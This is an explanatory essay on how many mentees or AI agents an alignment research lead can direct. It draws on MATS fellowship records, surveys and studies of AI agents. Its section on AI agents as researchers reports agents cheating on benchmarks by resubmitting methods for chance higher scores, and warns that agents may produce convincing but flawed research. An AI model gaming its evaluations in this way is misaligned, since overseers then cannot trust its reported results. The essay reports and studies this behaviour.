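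Practice varies even among papers involving the same company. OpenAI signed the unit distance paper as a company, whereas one of its employees signed the physics paper on behalf of ChatGPT. Meanwhile, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Some of this rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit that they use AI.

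These customs make author lists even less useful for measuring teams. A database that counts each signature as one author would record the unit distance paper as having a single author. Kakaes notes in *Transformation* that it was controversial who deserved credit when OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A list of human names could not show how much of such a project the people did themselves.

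### AI tools and the size of research teams

AI could make teams smaller if it does work that people would otherwise do. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, based on their titles and abstracts, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%. They then compared the scientists on papers that used AI methods with those on papers that did not, counting a scientist as "junior" until they had led a research project.

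| Average number of authors | Papers without AI | Papers with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Total | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

Junior scientists account for about two thirds of the gap. This is consistent with AI doing the routine work they usually do, such as sorting images or processing data.

Differences between projects are at least as plausible an explanation. A biologist who analyses a public database with machine learning doesn't need anyone to run experiments, and would have needed fewer coauthors even with older statistical methods. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters in areas with plenty of data. The study also covers papers from as far back as 1980, and its most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which can classify or simplify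 data but can't write code or plan an experiment. It therefore gives little indication of how the AI agents of late 2026 will affect teams.

Hao and colleagues also report that juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, and that their expected time until doing so was 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for other juniors. The evidence that they were more likely to lead is weak, since the differences in four of the six fields met only a lenient statistical threshold (*p* < 0.2), and those in the other two did not meet even that. Ambitious students may also be quicker to learn new methods, which could explain some of the association.

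Later work has not found that teams are shrinking overall. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds that they kept growing between 2010 and 2025, and the AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal studied gained about one author on average over the four years in which ChatGPT appeared and spread. These findings don't contradict those of Hao and colleagues, who compared papers with and without AI rather than two periods. Papers with AI were so rare in their data that removing 1.33 authors from each would have lowered the average across all papers by only about 0.01. Bianchini and Coroama did compare periods, and they found only small changes after 2022 in how many authors took part in each task.

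Some researchers expect larger changes. In Scientific American, Hall quotes one who says the work AI can automate is the kind she would normally give to graduate students. If so, a PI might take on fewer students, or take on the same number and give each a harder project.

Author lists can't show whether AI has replaced students or let each student manage a project alone. Suppose a PI has four students who work in pairs and write two papers a year. With AI, each student can manage a project alone, and the group writes four papers a year. The number of students per paper has halved, as it would if AI had replaced half of them, but the PI still supervises four students and now has twice as many projects to follow.

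## Records of alignment training programmes

Many newcomers enter AI alignment research through fellowships, short programmes that pay them to do a research project under an experienced mentor. Unlike the author lists on AI companies' papers, fellowship records show how many people directed research and how many worked under direction, though they seldom show who directed whom.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs the best-documented fellowship, which takes place in Berkeley and London and has 631 alumni. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and can then apply to extend for 6 to 12 months.

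### Fellows per mentor

MATS ran its first full-scale cohort in summer 2022, with 31 fellows and seven mentors. In summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it planned its largest cohort yet for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives two counts of mentors for the same cohort, 20 and 23, perhaps because some mentors worked jointly.

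| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The two cohorts between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025 had about 80 to 90 fellows each, according to MATS (2025). MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, but its *Autumn 2026* does not give the size of the newest cohort.

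In four years, the ratio of fellows to mentors at MATS fell from more than four to just over one. A typical mentor may still direct more than one person, partly because many mentors share projects. MATS groups people into streams, each with its own research agenda. In the largest stream of summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations proposed projects, and fellows chose among them. Each project had a primary mentor, who made the main decisions, and some also had co-mentors, who could be just as involved. If four fellows work in pairs on two projects, and four mentors all attend both projects' weekly meetings, every mentor has four fellows to follow, but the ratio is 1, the same as if each mentor took one fellow.

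Uneven streams also make the ratio misleading. Suppose that one mentor has seven fellows and five mentors have one each. The average mentor has two fellows, but most of the fellows are in the stream of seven. The average fellow's mentor has

mean + variance / mean = 2 + 5/2 = 4.5 fellows

In the summer 2024 cohort, the median fellow's mentor had two fellows. In the following winter cohort the figure was three, according to provisional counts that treated joint mentors as one. The typical fellow's stream therefore grew while the overall ratio was falling.

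The ratio also leaves out fellows from earlier cohorts. Of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, 36 stayed for the extension. Suppose that a mentor takes three fellows in each of three cohorts a year, and that two of the three stay for another six months. On average the mentor then has three extension fellows at any time, and three new ones as well whenever a cohort is running. The table would show three fellows for this mentor, who would often have six. (Extension fellows usually see their mentors less often than new ones do.)

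The ratio also does not show how many fellows mentors were willing to take. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, an average of 2.6 each, but MATS expected to admit only 80. In winter 2023–24 MATS was short of money, and most mentors got fewer fellows than they had requested. It gave each place to the mentor with whom it thought another fellow would achieve the most. An experienced mentor could therefore get a fourth fellow before a less experienced one got a first, but a new mentor's first fellow might take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth. MATS staff evidently believed that marginal output falls somewhere before the eighth fellow, but they reported no measurements to support this judgement.

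Comparable figures for other fellowships, such as SPAR, LASR Labs, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, are hard to find. Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which studies research topics rather than mentors' workloads. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes many more programmes but is meant for applicants. A list of projects can show what mentors offered to supervise, but not how many fellows, if any, joined each project.

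### Hours with a mentor

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. This varies by stream, as these examples from summer and autumn 2026 show.

| Stream | Regular meetings |
|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, on explaining how neural networks behave | At least 1 hour a week, and often 2 to 3 |
| Agent foundations, on when people can justifiably trust AI | 1 hour alone and 2 hours in a group each week |
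| Scheming, on whether AI models deceive their overseers | 1 hour a week |
| Arthur Conmy's stream on interpretability | 1 hour a week, in a group |
| AI and biosecurity | Two half-hours a week |
| Physical defences against pathogens | 30 to 60 minutes a week |

In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a research manager at the London office gives a lower figure of 30 minutes for the default weekly meeting, which is devoted entirely to the research. Both figures could be right if the official hour includes time spent reading drafts and answering messages.

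Fellows in winter 2023–24 reported more contact than either figure. Their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of 3.0, so a minority must have received much more than the rest. If all of this time was one-to-one, the 20 to 23 mentors would have spent an average of eight or nine hours a week each on the 63 fellows. The true figure was probably lower, because two fellows in the same meeting would each have counted it. Even so, the typical fellow probably had more contact with their mentor than the typical doctoral student has with a supervisor.

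Some fellows got less attention from their mentors. One described meetings of 20 to 30 minutes in the final weeks, spent mostly on updating the mentor. Another said their mentor knew only the outline of the project, which was good for intellectual freedom, but they wanted more involvement. That fellow got help from another fellow and a research manager instead.

#### Eight fellows in pairs

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, runs one of the larger streams. For winter 2026 he planned to take about eight fellows, who would work in pairs. Each pair would write a paper and meet with him for 1.5 hours every week.

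Four 90-minute meetings, each with a pair of fellows, take Nanda six hours. Eight separate one-hour meetings would take eight hours and give each fellow less time with Nanda. This reduction in meeting time is the saving from shared projects in the time budget for principal investigators. The six hours exclude messages, reading drafts and preparation.

Nanda's fellows seem to do well, typically publishing at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference, but his selection process is unusually demanding. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a small research project, and roughly 32 of them enter a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Only about eight continue. By that point Nanda has seen each of them do research, and they have learned a good deal without much individual supervision.

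Nanda's example shows that one person with a full-time job can direct eight carefully chosen fellows who work in pairs. It is weaker evidence about eight ordinary beginners with separate projects. It also doesn't show that eight is the limit, or that each fellow learns as much as they would in a group of four. The number of fellows also understates his work. In summer 2025 he had eight fellows, but he also helped eight to ten other people, who had not progressed beyond the online phase, turn their sprint projects into papers.

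### The cost of one more fellow

Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 mentors what they would have given up to take another fellow. Of those who answered, 95% would have taken at least some of the time from their own projects, and 20% would have taken time from their other fellows. If all 20 mentors answered, these percentages correspond to 19 and four mentors, respectively.

Most mentors thought they could add a fellow at that winter's group sizes without neglecting the others, as long as they did less research of their own. That is plausible, since most had fewer fellows than they had asked for. The answers are weak evidence about larger groups, whose mentors would have less research time left to give up. Mentors may also have been reluctant to admit that they would give their existing fellows less attention.

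Fellows also make up for some of the time they take from a mentor's own projects. Mentors choose them partly for their ability to contribute to the mentor's agenda, and many work on questions the mentor would have liked to study anyway. The survey measured the time an extra fellow would take but did not estimate what that fellow would contribute.

Mentors also spend time choosing fellows, which the weekly hours don't include. In winter 2023–24 they selected 15% of 429 applicants, often using difficult tests that needed marking. In summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied, MATS introduced a central review that cut the pool to around 600 before applicants reached individual streams.

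### Research managers

A research manager does some of the work that would otherwise fall to the mentor or go undone. MATS used to offer fellows optional coaching on topics such as productivity and career plans, but the coaches seldom spoke to mentors. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his fellows weekly to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS extended the arrangement to most of the programme that winter.

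At the end of the winter cohort, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows and mentors to estimate what the managers had been worth to them.

| Estimated benefit over ten weeks | Fellows, median | Fellows, mean | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Extra productive hours | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Equivalent grant | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

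The totals imply that only about 15 mentors answered. The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. A fellow works about 400 hours in ten weeks, so ten extra hours would be a gain of 2.5%, not 10%. The managers may have helped fellows choose better tasks, which would raise what they accomplished without adding hours, or people may be poor at estimating these gains. Nobody compared fellows who had a manager with similar fellows who did not.

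The hours mentors save matter most for group size. Four hours over ten weeks is 24 minutes a week, less than half the one-hour minimum another fellow would need. The mean of 8.9 hours is also slightly less than the ten hours needed for one more fellow. Rocket and colleagues expected research managers to increase the number of fellows a mentor could support once MATS had more money. These estimates suggest an increase of about one fellow at most, although a mentor with eight fellows might save more time than one with three.

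Research managers saved mentors little time, partly because they mostly did things that mentors would have left undone. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the same help, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. A manager can therefore improve a fellow's experience considerably without freeing much of the mentor's week. Better information can even add to a mentor's work, as when one mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after a manager passed on feedback from fellows.

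These are old figures from a much smaller programme. A later MATS report covers the extension from April to July 2024. Research managers were more helpful during the extension than during the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows worked more independently. This suggests that managers are most useful when fellows have little supervision, but the evidence comes from surveys of 16 and 18 people out of 36. Some junior fellows were unsure what to ask a manager for. The report includes no survey of mentors, so it has no newer estimate of the time they saved.

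By 2026 research managers were meeting most fellows and mentors every week. The London manager describes helping with everything except the research, including job applications, disputes and sleep. This lets the mentor spend a short meeting on technical questions. But a manager who doesn't know the field can't easily tell whether an experiment is worth running. In winter 2023–24, 40% of mentors with a manager thought the manager would benefit from more research experience.

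### Whether senior supervision limits growth

Many people in AI safety think the field could train and employ more researchers if there were more senior people to supervise them. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI safety organisations. He concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by hiring mainly people who need little supervision. Many promising juniors then can't get the experience they would need to supervise others later.

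Interviews are good evidence of why managers decide as they do. A hiring manager who reports rejecting a capable junior because nobody had time to train them is worth believing. But a manager who has never run a larger group can't know from experience what would happen in one. Teichman's report doesn't give the number of juniors at which quality begins to suffer, and it is, in its own words, "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". MATS also chose the organisations, and as a training programme it has an interest in what they need.

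Some evidence points to limits other than supervision. Teichman found that a few large organisations had room for more people but could not get approval to hire them. In winter 2023–24, MATS called mentor time its limiting constraint, yet it lacked the money to give most mentors the fellows they wanted. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, about twice as many as took part. Supervision could still be scarce if many of these applicants would have been poor mentors. In that case, the shortage is of mentors MATS trusts, and their number depends partly on how strictly MATS selects them.

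*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, reaches a similar conclusion. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, and describes senior mentors and research managers as especially hard to find. It relies heavily on Teichman's interviews, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations, though it also cites supporting research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses.

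A rough calculation shows why a shortage of mentors is plausible. At four fellows per mentor, 2,000 fellows would need 500 mentor places a year. At the ratio MATS planned for summer 2026, they would need nearly 1,700. Rocket and colleagues put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers in early 2024. The field has grown since then, and one mentor can fill several places a year, but many of those researchers were presumably too junior to mentor anyone. However, the review reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so mentors' time is probably not the only constraint. Programmes may be leaving places empty because they can't find applicants who meet their standards.

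AI tools could increase or decrease the supervision that juniors need. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers got more out of AI agents because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and produced work that others had to rewrite. A mentor whose fellows use agents may therefore have more results to check each week. But agents can also answer the routine technical questions that once filled a meeting. The interviews took place a year ago, when models were weaker, and no programme has reported how mentors' hours have changed since.

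### Outcomes and the number of mentees

No alignment training programme seems to have published the most useful record, which would show whether fellows do better or worse when their mentor supervises more of them. MATS comes closest, because it collects mentors' ratings of fellows and tracks alumni's publications.

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection process, reports that mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The document appears to be largely the work of an AI system, so its details warrant some caution. The stable ratings also don't show that group size is unimportant, because mentors probably judge fellows against what they have come to expect, and a mentor with eight fellows may know each one's work less well than a mentor with two. Nor did the ratings distinguish very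 well between a fellow's different qualities, since mentors who scored a fellow highly on one tended to do so on all of them.

A companion analysis, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, tested how well application information predicted the ratings. This information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The analysis attributes much of the rest to factors that arose after admission, such as the project and the fit between fellow and mentor. Stream size could be another such factor, but the analysis did not test it.

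Comparing large streams with small ones would not show how stream size affects fellows, because MATS gives more places to mentors it rates highly. Fellows in large streams might do better because of their mentor, despite the crowding. Studies of university laboratories have the same endogeneity problem. MATS could reduce it by comparing fellows who had the same mentor in different cohorts, when the mentor's stream was larger or smaller. Nanda, for instance, had ten fellows in winter 2023–24 and eight in summer 2025. MATS could also compare mentors who asked for the same number of fellows but got different numbers because funding was short, adjusting for its ratings of them.

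Either comparison would need several cohorts and an outcome that the mentor doesn't judge, such as an outside researcher's assessment of the fellow's work two years later. If assessments on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure), detecting a half-point difference would take about 144 fellows from large streams and 144 from small ones, or roughly three cohorts the size of summer 2025. In practice it would take more, because assessments of fellows who share a mentor are not independent.

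## Estimating how many mentees an alignment research lead can direct

Without records of how fellows fare in groups of different sizes, an estimate has to start from the mentor's hours. The time budget for principal investigators divides the hours a lead has for supervision by the hours each mentee needs. Records from MATS roughly show how much time mentees get, but the hours a lead can spare depend on their job.

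### Three cases

The estimate assumes that each mentee takes 2 hours of the lead's time a week, with a range of 1 to 3. These values come from MATS, which tells fellows to expect at least 1 hour of contact a week. In winter 2023–24, its fellows reported a median of 2 hours and a mean of 3.

A lead who mentors alongside a full research job might have 6 hours a week for mentoring (range 4 to 8). A lead whose main work is supervision might have 20 (range 15 to 25). These figures are guesses, though the first matches the six hours that Neel Nanda's weekly meetings with four pairs of fellows would take.

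Other people can reduce the time a lead spends on each mentee. A research manager saved the median mentor 24 minutes a week. Senior members, such as staff researchers or experienced fellows, can save much more by supervising juniors, as postdocs do in a laboratory. If a senior member supervises three juniors, and the lead spends 2 hours a week with the senior member and half an hour with each junior, the lead spends 3.5 hours on four people, or about 0.9 hours per person. A range of 0.7 to 1.5 hours allows for leads who check the juniors' work less or more closely.

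| Lead's situation | Hours a week for supervision | Hours per person | People directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full research job | 6 (4 to 8) | 2 (1 to 3) | 3 (1 to 8) |
| Supervision is the main work | 20 (15 to 25) | 2 (1 to 3) | 10 (5 to 25) |
| Full research job, with a research manager | 6.4 (4.4 to 8.4) | 2 (1 to 3) | 3 (1 to 8) |
| Full research job, with senior members who supervise | 6 (4 to 8) | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.5) | 7 (3 to 11) |

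The low end of each range combines the fewest hours with the most demanding mentees, and the high end does the reverse, so most leads should fall well inside the range. The seven people in the last row would be about two senior members and five juniors.

Prospective MATS mentors for winter 2024–25 asked for 2.6 fellows each on average, close to the estimate of three. This supports the estimate only weakly, because mentors probably did similar arithmetic and could all be wrong in the same way.

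Making supervision the lead's main work has the largest effect of any single change in the assumptions, raising the estimate from three mentees to ten, but few researchers want to change jobs to take more fellows. For a lead who keeps a research job, the most important unknown is how much time a mentee needs. Such a lead can direct two mentees who need 3 hours each, or six who need 1 hour each. Varying the lead's own hours from 4 to 8 only moves the estimate from two to four, and having a research manager adds 0.2. The figure of 2 hours per mentee is weak evidence of need because it records the time fellows got, and some of them might have done just as well with half as much.

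### Three meanings of "too many"

A lead can have too many mentees for their own research, for the mentees, or for the group's total output, and these three limits can differ widely. In the invented example below, a lead has 20 hours a week to divide between research and supervision. Ten hours of the lead's research produce one unit of output. A mentee produces one unit with 2 hours of supervision, 0.7 with 1 hour and 0.3 with half an hour.

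| Mentees | Hours for each | Lead's own output | Mentees' output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The lead's own work suffers as soon as they take on one mentee. The mentees start to suffer when there are more than ten, but the group's total output keeps rising up to at least 20 mentees. A lead, a mentee and a funder could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same group is too large.

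There is some evidence about the first two limits. Rocket and colleagues report that 74% of the mentors who answered their survey would otherwise have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing, so mentoring took time from their research from the start. They also report that 20% would have made time for another fellow by spending less on their existing ones, so a few mentors may already have been close to the second limit with around three fellows each. Nobody seems to have observed the third limit in an alignment group.

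### Differences between biology and alignment

The British biology groups that Cook and colleagues surveyed averaged 6.3 members besides the PI, twice the estimate for an alignment lead with a research job. Several differences between the fields could justify a smaller number for alignment.

If a lead spends ten hours choosing a mentee and settling on a project, that comes to about two and a half minutes a week over a five-year doctorate, but an hour a week over a ten-week fellowship. Adding that hour to the two hours of supervision would cut the estimate from three mentees to two. If the fellow stays for another six months, the hour falls to about 17 minutes. Extensions also give the lead experienced fellows who can help new ones, as older doctoral students do in a biology laboratory.

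Many alignment questions are also not yet well defined. A biologist can often give a student the next experiment in an established series, whereas an alignment fellow may spend three weeks finding out that the question was badly posed. The lead then has to help find a better one while there is still time to answer it. The need for this help varies within the field, since a fellow who measures how often models obey harmful requests has a clearer task than one who studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

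Alignment research usually needs computers rather than a laboratory bench, so a lead should save some time by not having to teach delicate manual techniques or share out an expensive microscope. However, an experiment on a small model can finish within an hour, and each result may require a decision about what to try next. A student who has to wait two weeks for cells to grow faces fewer such decisions.

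The biology results on output are the hardest to transfer. Each extra member of a British group was associated with 1.9 more papers over five years, which would be 0.07 papers in ten weeks. A fellow's paper may also appear months after the programme, or the work may appear only as a blog post. So even a large programme could not easily use papers to estimate the elasticity of output with respect to group size, and the biology figures can't show what one more fellow adds. The arithmetic of the lead's time does carry over, as does the warning that successful leads attract both more mentees and better ones.

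### The case for larger and smaller groups

The argument for larger groups is that experienced leads are scarce, and most people they turn away won't find another mentor. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely have been doing without the programme. Only 13% said they would have done alignment research with another mentor, while 24% would have done it alone and 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment.

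The argument for crowding depends heavily on what the rejected applicants would do otherwise. In the invented example, going from 10 mentees to 20 raises the mentees' total output from 10 units to 14. If the extra ten would have produced 0.4 units each without the lead, admitting them adds nothing. If they would have left the field and produced nothing, admitting them adds four units.

Fellows also learn from one another. At the Alignment Research Center, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with others or learning about their research, according to MATS. In winter 2023–24, only 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and the median fellow met five potential collaborators. But these benefits come mostly from having many fellows in one building. Two mentees under one lead can get nearly all of these benefits in a cohort of a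 hundred, so peer learning is a better argument for large programmes than for large groups under one lead.

The case for smaller groups rests on the need to teach judgement, which researchers often call "taste". It includes choosing a promising question, deciding which assumption to test and knowing when to give up. In John Teichman's interviews for MATS, organisations described this as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It is hard to write down, so people presumably learn much of it by watching an experienced researcher make decisions and getting criticism of their own. A lead with ten mentees has less time to explain to each one why an idea is bad, and may just tell them what to do.

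Fellows' own ratings weakly support this account. They thought their research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of ten during the winter programme, compared with 1.93 for their breadth of knowledge. However, self-ratings of judgement are unreliable, and nobody compared fellows in small and large groups. Close contact can also hide a mentee's lack of independence, because someone who sees the lead every day may produce an excellent paper without having made a difficult decision. Teichman's interviewees said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision.

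### AI agents as researchers

AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, now do some of the work leads give to mentees. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), in small AI models.

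Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on several standard tests, called benchmarks, and the agent posted the score on a forum all five could read. They continued for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the method with the highest score also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

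For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a lead could afford many more attempts by them.

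Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's opening idea seems to add little when a problem has good benchmarks. People still had to choose the problems, select the benchmarks and write the rules. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects agents to continue improving measurable scores and people to continue deciding which scores are worth improving.

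Benchmark scores also replaced most of the supervision. A lead who spent ten minutes reading about each of the 150 methods for one problem would have needed 25 hours. But agents can cheat on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Agents do less well on ordinary work that isn't scored automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could also produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lead who directs more agents would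 then receive more of these errors and have less time to find each one.

### AI models as judges of research

Agents would need less direction if they could tell good proposals from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that a model had written and experienced researchers had scored. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

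Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would often score from 40 to 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, as they do when a lead has to choose between two ways a mentee suggests to run a project. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but Baig and colleagues did find signs that models' judgments depend too much on how well a proposal fits the question.

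The researchers' judgement was not very reliable either. Before they discussed the proposals in pairs, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when they had talked and felt strongly confident, and reached 77% only for proposals whose scores were far apart. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models could not talk to each other, and one of the researchers behind the test agreed that a fairer comparison would be with pairs of people after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

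The test therefore doesn't show that one lead working alone judges proposals better than a model. It suggests that leads should discuss important choices with a colleague before committing a mentee to ten weeks of work. The budget above does not include time for these discussions.

AI models also have trouble writing promising proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers went on to publish. The models identified the topics researchers were working on, but rarely the specific approaches they chose. In blind comparisons by experts, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected success.

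If agents remain better at carrying out research than at judging it, they will make the lead's judgement scarcer, but the number of mentees a lead can direct could rise or fall. Suppose, as an invented example, that the lead's 2 hours with each mentee are split evenly between technical help and deciding what the results mean and what to do next, and that agents halve the technical help but double the number of results. If the lead has to judge all the results, each mentee takes 2.5 hours, and a lead with 6 hours can direct only 2.4 mentees. If the mentees can judge the extra results themselves, each takes 1.5 hours and the lead can direct four. Mentees with good judgement would in effect become the senior members of the third case, with agents as their juniors.

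### How many people or agents one lead can follow

There is little direct evidence on how many research agents one person can supervise well. The closest experiments are on people who control robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one operator can run:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

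Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. A robot that can work for nine minutes after one minute of instruction has a fan-out of ten.

Earlier studies cited in that paper found that an operator could command eight to 12 robots at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which returns diminished after about eight robots, but stresses that the number depends on the task. It was much lower in the search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), where fan-out was 1.66 for robots that could not plan and 2.30 for robots that could. These figures don't set a limit on how many mentees a lead can direct, because mentees can notice their own mistakes and ask for help.

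The formula is more useful than the robot figures. A mentee who works for 38 hours after 2 hours of supervision has a fan-out of 20. A lead who can spend only 6 of 40 hours on supervision can direct 15% of that number, again three.

The formula implies that faster agents help little unless they can also do more work between the lead's decisions. Suppose an agent works for three hours and then needs 15 minutes of the lead's attention, which gives a fan-out of 13. If a new model does the same work twice as fast, it needs attention after an hour and a half, and its fan-out falls to seven. Seven fast agents get about as much done as 13 slow ones because the lead can still make only four decisions an hour. Chen and colleagues' agents could run for two days because they could check their progress against a benchmark.

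A person can also start more agents than they can follow. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tests a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, measures both the most agents each person ran and how many they felt comfortable supervising. Alignment programmes could ask mentors for both numbers, for fellows as well as agents. They could also record how long each fellow works before needing a decision from the mentor, which would replace the weakest assumption in the estimate with a measurement.
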